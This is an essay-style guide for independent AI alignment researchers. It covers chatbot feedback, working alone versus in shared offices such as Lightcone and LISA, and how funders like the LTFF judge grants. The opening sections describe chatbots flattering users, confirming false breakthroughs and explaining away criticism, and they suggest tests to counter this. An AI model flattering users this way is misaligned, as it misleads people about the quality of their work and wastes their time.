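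*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* explains why praise from a chatbot means little. Companies train these models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and the models are extremely good at working out from small clues what a particular user would like. A user who writes like a serious researcher close to solving a fundamental problem tends to get the replies an assistant would give in a film about that researcher's success. The author's rule of thumb was that a chatbot will praise anything more coherent than a 3 out of 10. Asking it to be "brutally honest" doesn't solve the problem, because the model then criticises everything.

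A model's feedback helps a researcher only if the model treats good and bad ideas differently. Suppose a researcher thinks an idea has a 10% chance of being good, and the model approves of 95% of good ideas and 85% of bad ones. Its approval raises the chance to only about 11%. A harsh model that rejects nearly all ideas, good and bad, is just as uninformative.

These claims come from one writer's experience with models from 2025, and newer models may be better. The 95% and 85% figures are invented. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study caught many real faults, but finding a fault is a different task from judging whether an idea deserves another six months of work. The Alignment Journal's organisers will let reviewers use AI freely, and single out Refine.ink, a specialised service that takes about half an hour and charges $30 to $50 a paper. They say its reports are generally considered much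 better than those of ordinary chatbots.

#### When a chatbot confirms a false discovery

A serious risk for someone working alone is that a chatbot persuades them they have made a breakthrough when they haven't. Scott Alexander, who runs Astral Codex Ten's grants, wrote in 2025 that a few of the 612 unsuccessful applicants were "suffering from LLM psychosis", and urged them to get help. If "a few" means between three and ten, that is roughly 0.5% to 1.6% of them. This is one person's impression of written applications to a programme that covers many fields, including corn and kidney donation, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is among alignment researchers.

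There are reasons to think they are more exposed than most people. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* includes a new framework for AI alignment, often involving evolution or recursion, in its list of typical false discoveries. Moderators at LessWrong have used "LLM sycophancy trap" as a reason for rejecting posts. eggsyntax, a researcher who has studied how models propose and test hypotheses, gives these warning signs, among others:

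- a model has confirmed the breakthrough in a long conversation, or with its memory of past conversations switched on;
- the person has never published peer-reviewed research in the area;
- the idea combines several fields and comes with new terminology;
- the model praises the person as well as the work, or treats their doubts as a sign that the idea is right;
- experts don't reply.

Most items on the list in eggsyntax's guide also describe an honest newcomer to conceptual alignment research. One commenter on the guide recognised their own project in the list and felt crushed and humiliated. They half-convinced themselves that the list didn't apply, because AI had only organised their reasoning, and kept working in constant dread. The experts they wrote to never answered. They wouldn't post the ideas publicly in case the ideas were good, so they decided to write a paper, because peer reviewers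 would have to seriously try to evaluate it. The commenter doesn't say whether the ideas turned out to be right, but a single competent reader could probably have spared them months of being unable to find out.

eggsyntax recommends a test that takes a few minutes:

1. Choose a strong model that has never discussed the idea, and use a new account or turn off all memory and personalisation.
2. Decide in advance how much weight to give the answer.
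3. Attach a document with the main claims and evidence, without saying who wrote it. Models often give validation instead of criticism when the user presents the work as their own.
4. Ask how valid and how new the work is, whether the mathematics is right, and whether this looks like real research or like a case of someone fooling themselves with AI.
5. Don't take a critical answer back to the original model, which will probably explain it away.

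The test isn't reliable. eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Google's Gemini because it started flattering users even with this prompt. The new model can also begin to flatter the user in a long conversation, once it has enough clues about what they want.

Another commenter thought that researchers should engage with each criticism instead of fixing its weight in advance. eggsyntax replied that people in this position have already had plenty of feedback on details, and will find it very easy to dismiss an overall verdict they don't like. Both seem right, but about different people. An experienced researcher can usually tell a good objection from a bad one, but someone who has spent 200 hours with an admiring chatbot may not be able to. The same commenter also suggested checking novelty by asking a model to search for earlier work on the idea. This is better than asking whether the idea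 is new, because a long search that finds nothing is more informative than a "yes".

A researcher can also test how good a model is as a critic by putting five deliberate mistakes into a copy of a finished draft, such as a reversed inequality or a claim that goes beyond the data, and asking the model to review it in a fresh session. If the model finds no other problems, that is much better evidence that the rest of the draft is sound when it caught four of the five mistakes than when it caught one. The test will probably overstate the model's ability, since planted mistakes are easier to spot than ones the researcher overlooked. It also helps to write down the draft's weak points before reading the model's review. The Alignment Journal similarly plans to show its reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own.

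Independent researchers who need strangers to read their drafts should write the prose themselves. Experienced readers have seen so many worthless papers written by language models that they stop reading when they recognise the style, even if the ideas are good and the draft includes a disclaimer.

### A test of progress to run alone

Altair counted posts, theorems and praise, but each of these can increase without the research progressing. It is better to write predictions in advance, have a stranger restate the result, and check whether anyone uses it. A researcher can do the first alone, and the other two require other people but not a supervisor.

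#### Write predictions in advance

The researcher should write down the result they expect from an experiment, how likely they think it is, and what the most obvious rival explanation predicts. eggsyntax advises looking for predictions that other theories don't make and registering them publicly, which is free. Public registration mainly helps convince other people, and private notes work just as well for the researcher's own purposes.

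The rival's prediction matters a great deal. Suppose the researcher starts by giving their idea a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and gets three successful predictions in a row. If the idea gave each success an 80% chance and the rival gave it 20%, each success multiplies the odds by four. After three they are 64 to 9, or about 88%. If the rival gave each success a 75% chance, each one multiplies the odds by only 1.07, and the researcher ends up at about 12%. Both records show three correct predictions out of three. (This assumes that the three tests are independent and that the rival is the only alternative.)

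In the six-month plan for testing a sycophancy fix, for example, sycophancy could return because the fix wears off or because later training damages the model. The first explanation passes a hard test only if sycophancy returns while the model's other scores hold steady.

A researcher makes too few predictions during a single grant for them to be a good measure of skill. Someone who makes ten predictions at 70% confidence, and is right 70% of the time in the long run, will get between five and nine correct about 92% of the time. Someone whose predictions are no better than coin flips will do so about 62% of the time. A researcher can also improve their score by predicting only outcomes they are nearly sure of.

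The method works less well for conceptual research. eggsyntax exempts pure mathematics, and commenters pointed out that much of the early value of some important theories, such as Darwin's, came from explaining what people had already observed. A conceptual researcher can still make predictions about their own work, for example that a certain lemma will hold, that a particular reader will raise a particular objection, or that at least one person will have used a definition by December. Altair could have made the last of these predictions in mid-2022, and its failure would have given him a clearer reason to publish the short version.

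#### Ask a stranger to restate the result

A researcher can test a write-up by giving it to someone who knows the field but has never heard them explain the idea. The researcher first writes down what the result claims, what would show it to be wrong, and who should do something differently because of it. The reader then answers the same questions in a few sentences, and the researcher compares the answers. If the reader can't say what would show the result to be wrong, the claim may be too vague to test.

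The Alignment Journal's review summaries are a professional version of this. ILIAD's organisers paid a reviewer an extra $100 to write one, so a researcher who has already hired a reader might expect to pay about the same for a summary.

Asking a stranger to restate a result tests only whether it is clear, since a stranger can restate a false result perfectly. Friends who have heard the idea before are less useful for this because they will fill in what the text leaves out. Even a good reader may fail to follow a correct proof if it is dense, as people found with Vanessa Kosoy's mathematics. A chatbot is a poor substitute for a human reader because it can fluently summarize almost anything, including text that makes no definite claim.

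#### Look for someone using it

The strongest evidence that research is useful is that someone else builds on it without being asked. They might run the code on a new model, cite a definition because their argument needs it, or drop a project because the result shows it won't work. Compliments, upvotes, and citations in a long list of related work don't count.

Other people take time to start using a result, and for conceptual work this can easily take longer than the grant lasts. A researcher who needs to know sooner whether a result is useful can ask a few people working on a related problem what they would do differently next week if it were true. Most will be polite, so a vague answer should count as a no. The researcher can also try to use the result themselves, as Altair did, although they are the most willing to overlook its flaws.

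People also use methods and tools for bad reasons. A convenient method can spread through a field before anyone notices that it doesn't measure what its users think it does, and people will adopt a well-known author's mediocre tool faster than a newcomer's good one. A lack of users in the first six months is therefore weak evidence against a newcomer's work, but a lack of users after two years would be much stronger evidence.

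## Working near others: paid companions, peer groups and shared offices

Hired reviewers and occasional calls with experts take up only a few hours of a six-month grant. A researcher who arranges both may still spend nearly every working day alone, which causes problems that better criticism doesn't solve.

### What isolation does

One person the LTFF paid to try independent research for two months found it hard to stay motivated and avoid procrastinating when working alone. Nobody told them whether they had done enough for the day or could take a holiday, so they could feel guilty about days off. They also found the work hard to explain to friends and family.

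Independent researchers in other fields describe similar problems. Asked on a forum what most held back their work, one said that working alone was a bigger problem than short-term funding, and that they looked for collaborators to stay motivated. Another, who had worked in academia, wanted someone with some distance from the project to advise them on how to tackle an open-ended problem and when to change direction, more than they wanted someone to keep them on schedule.

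Isolation also means fewer chance meetings. Richard Möhn, who lived in Kagoshima in southern Japan, wrote in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) that he didn't naturally meet alignment researchers there. He missed the best summer schools and conferences, and felt he lacked the time and money for the others. For family reasons, he didn't want to move. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on research projects, accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of the teams, but he couldn't raise the money to live on while it ran. Alex Altair, by contrast, got to know researchers at a Berkeley office and at a conference. He found that he could hold his own in conversation, and gave this as one reason he became more committed to alignment.

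These accounts don't show how common the problems are, because people who are happy working alone have less reason to write about it. Altair had nobody to discuss his research with regularly, yet he thought he was an especially good fit for independent work. Someone at an organisation relied on colleagues to comment on drafts and challenge their plans, but was still sure that many people were much more productive outside an organisation.

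### Company or criticism

Loneliness and a lack of criticism often occur together, but they need different remedies. A researcher in a friendly office where everyone else works on AI policy has company but nobody who can check a proof, while a researcher in a remote town can get good criticism from a weekly reviewer and still be lonely.

Researchers can usually tell whether they need company or a reviewer by keeping a simple record of their work for a month or two. If they planned 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed 12, company will probably help more. If they worked the hours, but a reviewer found a mistake in week eight that they had made in week two, they need a reviewer sooner. Someone with both problems should probably start with the hours, because a reviewer needs something to read.

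### Peer groups

Researchers in the same position can meet by video for free. In 2019, Möhn advertised for one to three other junior researchers in *Looking for remote writing partners for AI alignment*. He proposed a weekly call, with 15 minutes for each person, to discuss their progress, review each other's drafts and keep each other disciplined.

He took the idea from *The Craft of Research*, a handbook for students and academics. It suggests that each member begin by explaining what they are working on, what they want to find out and what this would help others understand. The handbook claims that discipline is the main benefit for most writers, because it is easier to keep to a schedule when they have to report to others.

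With four members, the call takes an hour a week, or 26 hours over six months. For someone who does 20 hours of concentrated work a week, that is about 5% of it. In return, the group spends six and a half hours on each member's project.

Möhn's group started in October 2019 and ended sometime in 2020. He advertised for more members on 18 January 2020, and GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, shows no comments on the post. He had asked people to answer his first advertisement privately, so some may have joined without commenting.

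*I'm leaving AI alignment* mentions the group only in a list of things Möhn had done, so it is hard to tell whether it helped. He wished he had had a patient mentor from the beginning of 2016, with time for a weekly video call, who would set the structure because he didn't know what a good one looked like. He later added that this mentor should have noticed his weak grounding in machine learning and told him to spend a year or two studying before trying to produce results.

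A group of beginners was unlikely to give Möhn that advice. He rated his own knowledge of mathematics and machine learning as rather low, and he was willing to meet anyone interested, whatever their topic. Peers can easily see that someone has written nothing for two weeks, but they may not know enough to see that the project is too advanced for that person.

In spring 2026, *Join my AI Safety Writing Group* offered a two-hour video call every week or fortnight. Members would write quietly for about an hour, cameras on or off, then share their work and ask for comments on particular parts. The group was open to anyone writing about AI safety, including novelists and poets, so someone with a technical draft might get encouragement but no useful check on their mathematics. *Join ASAP* invites people to the AI Safety Accountability Programme, which is mainly for newcomers to the field. Its organiser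 also welcomed people already working in AI safety, but expected them to get slightly less out of it.

### Paying someone to sit nearby

In *My first year in AI alignment*, Altair described a lifelong problem with attention as his biggest obstacle. It had kept him out of research and made even software engineering a struggle, and stimulants helped only marginally. Halfway through 2022 he found that he worked much better when he paid someone to sit next to him, which people with attention disorders call body doubling.

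Altair looked for sociable graduate students who had to do computer work all day anyway, and paid them the minimum wage to do it beside him. He spent about 20% of the time talking through his own problems with them. Programmers call this rubber duck debugging, because explaining code aloud, even to a rubber duck, often exposes the mistake. The students often told him that they got more done in these sessions too. They may have said so out of politeness to the person paying them, but they gave up little by coming, since they could do their own work there.

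Altair called this the best intervention he had found so far and thought each extra hour of company gave him another hour of research. His main difficulty was finding enough people to cover more than 40 hours a week.

At an assumed wage of $17 an hour, company would cost:

- $17,680 over six months for 40 hours a week;
- $8,840 for 20 hours a week;
- $4,420 for two hours every weekday morning, which might be enough for someone who mainly has trouble getting started.

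The middle option is about 15% of a $60,000 grant. A researcher who does 520 hours of concentrated work on such a grant costs the funder about $115 per concentrated hour, so a companion at $17 an hour is worth paying for if each hour of company adds more than about nine minutes of concentrated work. Altair's companions seem to have added much more than that, though he had an unusually serious problem and judged the results himself.

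Other people may not need to pay. A commenter on Altair's account found that it helped a lot to work near someone else who was also working, but this became harder to arrange after they moved from the San Francisco Bay Area to the small town of Grass Valley. Two people who both want company can share a table or a video call. Altair said the arrangement had to be one-sided for him, so he paid. Anyone who pays a companion should ask an accountant whether this makes them an employer, and include the cost in their grant application.

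Body doubling didn't solve Altair's lack of feedback. Saying their ideas aloud to a student can help researchers notice their own mistakes, but the student probably can't tell whether a definition of optimisation is useful for alignment.

### A month at home and a month in an office

The LTFF's trial grantee worked at home for the first month, then got a desk in a local office for people involved in effective altruism. They reported that the office made a lot of difference. Coworkers got them to take breaks, and chatting during a break was much more refreshing than resting alone. They had people to complain to when they were stuck and to celebrate with when something worked. People nearby gave them quick feedback on their methods and results.

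Comparing two months of one person's work avoids some of the problems of comparing a researcher at home with another in an office. Ability, work habits and home life probably changed little between the months, but would differ a lot between two people. By the second month, though, the grantee had more practice, was working on different problems and had already decided they wanted to continue. Any of these might have made the second month better. The grantee probably also expected the office to help, and had only their own impressions to judge by.

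A researcher who has access to an office can run a better test over ten weeks:

1. Divide the weeks into five pairs.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which of the two weeks to spend in the office, and spend the other at home.
3. Write down the hours of concentrated work every evening.
4. Count the pairs in which the office week had more hours.

If the office makes no difference, the chance that the researcher works longer there in all five pairs of weeks is 1 in 32, or about 3%. With only four pairs the chance is 1 in 16, or just over 6%, so a two-month trial is slightly too short to be convincing. The test can show whether a particular office helps one researcher work longer, but not whether offices help researchers in general. Moving every week could also hide benefits that take time to develop, such as knowing a coworker well enough to ask for help.

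### Whether sitting together brings more criticism

The best evidence on offices and criticism comes from software engineering. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) studied engineers at a large American online retailer. Colleagues there must review each change to important code before it goes live, and they leave written comments for its author. The researchers counted 174,014 comments on 29,809 changes by 1,055 engineers between August 2019 and December 2020.

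Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. The arrangement often depended on whether a desk near the team was free when someone new joined. When the offices closed in 2020, everybody worked remotely, including the teams that had sat together. If sitting together had caused the extra comments, the gap in comments between the two kinds of team should then have shrunk.

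| | Extra comments per change for teams that sat together | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Offices open | 1.92 | 23.9% |
| Offices closed | 0.57 | 7.1% |
| Fall in the gap | 1.35 | 16.8% |

After also allowing for fixed differences between individual engineers, Emanuel and colleagues estimated the fall at 1.47 comments, or 18.3%. A fall that large would be very unlikely if distance made no difference (p = 0.0026). As expected, the gap between the two groups didn't change for comments from people outside each team, whose distance from the engineers had changed by about the same amount in both groups.

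The extra comments included substantive feedback. Emanuel and colleagues hired engineers to rate 5,377 comments, then trained a program on the ratings to score the rest. The number of comments that the program predicted would be helpful, well explained or likely to change the code fell by 21% to 23%, more than comments overall. About half of the lost feedback came from follow-up exchanges, and engineers who sat with their teams asked more follow-up questions.

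Teams whose members were ten minutes' walk apart got no more feedback than teams spread across the country. Even two people in the same building exchanged 14.5% fewer comments if another teammate worked in a different building, probably because the whole team then held its meetings online.

The youngest engineers and those who had recently joined the company lost the most feedback when the offices closed, and women lost much more than men. Emanuel and colleagues found no detectable effect on people who were neither young nor new to the company. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near colleagues who needed their help.

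The study is a working paper, last revised in June 2026, and has not been peer reviewed. Its design is much stronger than a comparison of office workers with home workers, because the closures affected everyone whether or not they wanted to work remotely. It may still mislead an independent researcher. Managers expected the engineers' teammates to review code, while people at nearby desks in a shared office usually have their own projects and no duty to read anyone else's work. The study also can't show whether sitting near people from *other* teams brings more feedback, which is the benefit a shared office would offer.

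Experienced people may also find it harder to spare time for newcomers outside a company. A company can pay a senior engineer to spend part of the week helping others, but a senior researcher in a shared office has to take that time from their own grant-funded work. A newcomer could offer something in return, as Jay Bailey did when he took over engineering tasks for his collaborator.

For someone who already has a collaborator, the findings suggest sitting close together, even in a less impressive office. Emanuel and colleagues cite research that found academics on different floors write fewer papers together.

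### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and now Lightcone Commons, opened a free shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Oliver Habryka, its head, and his colleague Ben Pace explained why they closed it. They estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices, including guests and people who came only for parties. Three organisations had their main office there, and more than 100 people had something close to permanent access.

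#### Whom Lightcone admitted

Pace described three considerations that settled most decisions about membership:

- whether the Lightcone team respected the person's work on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster);
- whether the person or their organisation was in good standing in the effective altruism community, for example because people read their research widely or a major funder supported them;
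- whether they would put off many other people, or had seriously broken the community's norms, for instance by lying or by sexual assault.

Pace regretted that concern for his standing in the community had dominated his choices for the last year. Habryka gave in to strong social pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward, and later thought this was probably a terrible mistake. An independent researcher with no well-known employer or funder would have found it hardest to meet these social standards, and might also have needed the company most.

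#### What it cost

| Item | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Rent | $70,000 |
| Food and drink | $35,000 |
| Contractors | $5,000 |
| Lightcone's own staff, at about $75,000 a year | $6,250 |
| Total | $116,250 |

If 100 members came in a typical week, the offices cost about $1,160 a month per member, or roughly $270 a week. Habryka thought that guests raised the total number of visitors by 30% to 50%, which would lower the cost to between $775 and $895 a month per person. If only 60 members came and brought no guests, it would be about $1,940 a month per member.

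Lightcone paid about one and a half times as much rent as it needed to. It started in a building run by WeWork, which leases furnished offices, so that it could open within three weeks. It then kept paying for the freedom to leave at short notice while it looked for somewhere permanent. With lower rent, 100 weekly visitors would have cost about $930 a month each.

Food and drink came to $350 of the $1,160, and most visitors would have had to buy lunch anyway. That leaves about $810. If a researcher's stipend was $10,000 a month, the offices would have been worth it to a funder if they made the researcher about 8% more productive, but nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

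One reader put the offices' operating costs at $3 million, based on a list of Lightcone's income for 2022. The monthly figures come to only about $1.4 million a year. Most likely, Lightcone raised $3 million for the offices in 2022 but didn't spend it all that year. At $116,250 a month, the offices would have cost about $2.3 million over the 20 months they were open, which $3 million would have covered. The larger figure might also include salaries, furniture or other buildings that Lightcone was renting. When the reader asked, Lightcone had not yet published its accounts for 2022. If the offices did cost $3 million in a year, that would be $2,500 a month for each of 100 weekly visitors.

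#### Why it closed

On 26 January 2023, Pace told members that the offices would close on 24 March. Habryka had opened them on the assumption that the people using them belonged to a community roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. His main reason for closing them was doubt about this assumption, not about how well the offices worked. He had had these doubts for some time, and the collapse of FTX made them much stronger.

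He suspected that alignment research had made AI systems easier to sell and so attracted investment into the field, and that people worried about AI had played a large part in founding the companies building it. He thought his own work was likely enough to be harmful that he no longer wanted to help the whole community grow.

Pace shared these worries, but he also had complaints about the offices themselves. He thought he would need to spend at least a fifth of his week in the building to understand what was happening there, which took time from Lightcone's other work. He found an office hard to experiment with, because members mostly needed to be given a desk and left alone. He also thought that few new projects had come from people who met there, though some who already knew each other well did collaborate. The exceptions included Alex Mennen's mathematics talks, John Wentworth's exercises,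 and the teams working on Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's theory of human values.

His impression is consistent with the findings of Emanuel and colleagues, who studied engineers who already had teammates and shared projects. People may sit near each other and enjoy lunch together for a year without ever reading each other's drafts.

Habryka also worried about putting so many alignment researchers in one place. Many people told him they thought more clearly after they left Berkeley or spent less time with the core of the community. He didn't know whether their work had improved. But if they were right, a shared office could weaken one of Wentworth's arguments for independent research, which is that new approaches need people who aren't committed to senior researchers' strategies.

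It is unclear whether the offices improved anyone's research. Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other members, for about 45 minutes each. He learned of several good effects he hadn't known about, though he didn't list them, and became more hopeful about projects like this. Lightcone could have learned more by asking members to record their working hours and the comments they got on drafts for a month before the closure and a month after.

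Lightcone had planned to move the offices to the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel it was renovating. The hotel became Lighthaven, which is mostly a venue for events and programmes. Habryka later said that only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own staff, were based there permanently, and that he felt good about supporting all of them. Lighthaven charges for most things, which he thought made people less sycophantic towards the hosts. Pace had suggested keeping a small office for independent researchers, but Lighthaven gives few of them a place to work every day.

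### Offices that take individuals in 2026

In London, independent researchers can apply to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). Fox, Brozowski and colleagues announced that it opened in September 2023 to support individual researchers and small organisations, and that it hosted groups such as Apollo Research and BlueDot. LISA has told potential donors that several grant-funded independent researchers worked there. It is still in use, since LASR Labs, a research programme that helps people move into AI safety jobs, expects participants in its winter 2027 round to work there full time.

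According to LISA's *Membership overview*, the basic option for individuals is visiting membership, which lets them use the communal areas, join the group's online chat and reserve space to work. LISA intends it partly for people who normally work elsewhere. Member organisations can reserve fixed desks for their staff.

An older version of LISA's membership page also listed resident members, so someone who wants a desk every day could ask whether individuals can still become residents and what it costs. Occasional visits may be enough for a researcher who mainly wants to meet people, because members can apply to join a calendar of events. LISA has used the calendar for research talks and a meeting after an effective altruism conference.

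Two other places have taken people from outside their staff. FAR.AI, Gleave's nonprofit, had its main office at the Lightcone Offices, and in 2023 it opened a shared office in Berkeley called FAR.Labs. The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR) runs a former hotel in Blackpool, in the north of England, and has offered residents free or cheap accommodation while they study or do research. Both choose people by application, and their terms have changed, so a researcher would need to check the current terms before budgeting for either.

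Living somewhere like CEEALAR provides company in the evenings as well as during the working day, and can make a grant last longer. Someone who cuts their spending from $6,000 to $4,000 a month can live on $45,000 for just over 11 months instead of seven and a half. Living there suits people who can leave home for several months, which Möhn probably could not have done.

A researcher who can't use any of these places or a Foresight Institute hub can rent an ordinary desk. When the Lightcone Offices closed, Pace told members that they could rent their rooms directly from WeWork for $1,000 to $6,000 a month, depending on the number of desks. Renting a desk alone doesn't put a researcher near others working on alignment, so two or three independent researchers in the same city would do better to share a room.

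Before moving to another city for an office, a researcher should ask to spend a week there and find out whether anyone who works there regularly would read a draft. They should also ask how long the office is funded, since the Lightcone Offices' members had only eight weeks to find somewhere else.

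## How a funder can judge what a grant produced

The LTFF published lists of its grants, often with its reasons for making them, but seldom reported what they produced. In June 2021, for *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere looked up the people and groups funded in the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds to find out. By then, all of them had had at least two years to produce something.

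### Sempere's review of 23 grants

Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each recipient. He wrote to a few of them but interviewed none, partly to see how much he could learn without interviews. He said he judged each grant by whether it had done what the fund's write-up hoped for, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed. He then put each grant in one of five classes.

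| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. That is 48% of the grants and about 40% of the money, yet Sempere wrote of a 30 to 40% success rate and did not explain the lower figure. The rate depends mostly on the six grants he could find little about:

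- counting all six as failures gives 11 out of 23, or 48%;
- leaving them out gives 11 out of 17, or 65%;
- counting all six as successes gives 17 out of 23, or 74%.

Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure. He then followed up on some of the grants and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so 48% is probably too low. The share of money is even less certain than the share of grants, because the six grants were larger than average.

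Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a possible conflict of interest. Counting all 28 grants widens the range to between 39% and 79%. The fund's report on its November 2020 round also lists a $41,337 grant to him. He was reviewing earlier rounds, but he had a reason to stay on good terms with the managers.

These percentages also cover other kinds of grants, so they are not success rates for independent researchers. One of the 23 grants went to someone who makes YouTube videos about alignment, and another to a community centre in Moscow. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, the April 2019 round also gave $50,000 each to the nonprofit Ought and to a postdoctoral researcher in psychology. Only about five of that round's 21 grants paid people to do their own alignment research or study for it.

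Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants, the video maker's and the community centre's. The video maker's average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, so he rated that grant more successful than expected. He said the grant's value depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors, which nobody had measured. For the community centre, he relied heavily on the organiser's account because the centre's website was in Russian.

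He told one reader his impression that most individuals who pursued a research direction had visible results, and that those who had none seemed to have started with vaguer plans. He warned that he might be calling a plan vague because it had failed. The review covered only one upskilling grant, so it can't show whether paying people to study works.

#### Past experience

Recipients who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than the rest. Sempere took this to suggest a system where people work on something for free, show they can do it, and get paid later. A collaborator who had read the full review had the same impression, and stressed that having done valuable work before is different from having an impressive background.

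This difference probably looks larger in a web search than it is. Experienced people tend to have a website, some readers and a habit of publishing, so their results are easier to find. A fund that pays only people who have already worked for free will favour those with savings or spare evenings. Sempere acknowledged that the system had tradeoffs but didn't list them.

#### Why the verdicts are private

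Sempere wrote a private version with a verdict on every grant and showed it to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He thought publishing it would do more harm. A researcher who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and a public review could lead others to treat them poorly. He assumed most such researchers had taken a reasonable risk that didn't pay off. His verdicts were also speculative, and a mistake would hurt a particular person.

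These are good reasons, but they mean no outsider can check how he sorted the grants. One recipient from 2019 wrote that they were happy for him to publish theirs. A fund could ask every recipient for this permission when it makes the grant, before anyone knows whether the result will be flattering.

Repeating the review would be harder now because the LTFF made public reports optional for grantees in 2021. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees who had received a total of $1.41 million asked not to have one, according to Bergal and colleagues. In the following eleven months, Zhang and colleagues omitted another 13 grantees who asked to be left out and removed the names of 25 more.

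### Why results are hard to judge

Even a manager who can read every report and draft has trouble deciding whether a research grant worked, partly because alignment researchers disagree about which directions are worth pursuing. The person judging the result may therefore never have thought the project was worthwhile.

The LTFF's grants to Alex Turner are the best-documented case. The fund gave him about $30,000 a year from 2019 to 2022. In 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team of five he led that was studying steering vectors, a way to change a language model's behaviour by adding to its internal signals while it runs. It then approved the $220,000 for a year of his own work, bringing the total to about $457,000.

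Habryka, who recommended the grants despite his doubts about Turner's direction, thought they were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. He saw the steering vectors as an obvious thing to try that might help, and wanted the field to do much more work like that. He thought Turner's theorems about why AI systems might seek power were worth having, but regretted that their formal academic style had led people to read too much into them.

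By 2022 Turner had dismissed his method for making agents cautious, which the early grants had helped pay for, so anyone judging those grants one at a time could have cited him to call them failures. Habryka was judging the whole series, including Turner's later work and his contributions to other people's discussions. Both views seem defensible, because the fund was paying for Turner's development as well as for particular results.

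But a manager who looks at a series this way can nearly always find something good in it, and Habryka was reviewing his own decisions. He also said he had no room to explain in depth how the work had changed his mind. A fund could make such judgements easier to check by recording separate ratings, for each grant, of how well the researcher did the work and how much the direction matters. A second reader who likes the direction could then rate both, and the fund would learn whether the two readers disagree about the researcher or only about the field.

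Results can also take longer than a grant lasts. In 2021 the fund renewed its support for a researcher it had funded twice before. Bergal and colleagues report that Adam Gleave, the manager responsible, couldn't fully assess the researcher's latest idea because nobody had written it up in detail yet. He would usually want to see several finished projects after that much funding, but he gave the researcher the benefit of the doubt because they had chosen risky problems and had already found a new flaw in a well-known approach. He planned to give more weight to concrete output next time.

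A manager can become less sure of a grant's value as evidence comes in. Linchuan Zhang at first felt shaky about the $200,000 he recommended in early 2022 for a forecasting platform, then felt really good about it. In June 2023 he wrote that he had grown more confused about its total value. The platform had users and an active team, but the fall in interest rates that had made start-ups valuable was over, and $200,000 was a much larger sacrifice now that the field had less money. Theoretical work that few people have read is considerably harder to value than a platform with users.

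### The fund's attempts at evaluation

Nicolae (2024) complained in *Review of Past Grants* that EA Funds reported what it paid out but not the outcomes. The post focused on a $100,000 grant for a video game about AI safety, and also criticised grants to independent researchers whose proposals had not yet led to published papers. Published papers are a poor standard for a field in which much of the work appears on forums, but Nicolae was right that outsiders had little else to judge by.

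In the comments on *Review of Past Grants*, the manager who had recommended the video game grant said he probably wouldn't recommend it again, because of the lack of high-quality results and because the funding landscape had changed since 2022, when money was abundant and good projects were hard to find. Only the first reason is about how the grant turned out. A useful review has to judge the outcome separately from the decision, since luck can make a sensible decision turn out badly or a bad one turn out well.

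Another manager agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations of its past grants. The manager wrote that the fund had already commissioned some but was unhappy with the results, and that finding a better way should be a priority for the next half of the year. The comment didn't explain what had been wrong with the evaluations. The manager also asked Nicolae for the list of disappointing grants, to compare it with the fund's private progress reports.

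Those reports were probably the best evidence anyone had. Three years earlier, Sempere had suggested that a funder could use grantees' reports to make reviews like his quick and routine. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done such a review.

*Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), by the donor-advice charity Giving What We Can, covers how the LTFF chose its grants but not what they produced. The charity spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated. It found that the LTFF had good applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but needed to record its reasons more often and in more detail. Thin records also make later reviews harder. Sempere, who measured grants against the fund's expectations, sometimes couldn't follow the write-ups that were supposed to state them.

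A review of one fund may not apply to its successor. When EA Funds closed the LTFF, it explained that the new team didn't keep the name because the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can came to the same conclusion in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* and will not rely on its LTFF evaluation when it considers TAIF. Sempere's review may be more relevant to Lightcone Commons, because Habryka led the team that chose the grants Sempere reviewed and is taking part in the platform's first round.

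TAIF says it will assess its impact in its quarterly reports. EA Funds plans to include private grants in the totals, which would fill one of the gaps in the LTFF's public record.

### Ways to follow a grant

A funder can learn more by keeping in touch with the researcher during the work. The table compares four methods for a six-month grant of $60,000. The hours are guesses, and every hour costs $100, no matter who spends it.

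| Method | Grantee's hours | Funder's or adviser's hours | Cost | What the funder learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | 8 | 1 | $900 | What the person finished and what they would do differently | Problems that the person hides or hasn't noticed |
| Mid-term call | 3 | 1 | $400 | Whether the work has stalled or changed topic | Errors in the work |
| Payment in two stages | 4 | 3 | $700 | Whether the person is still working on the project | Whether the work is any good |
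| Assigned adviser, one hour a fortnight | 13 | 13 | $2,600 | Mistakes, soon after they happen | The adviser's own blind spots |

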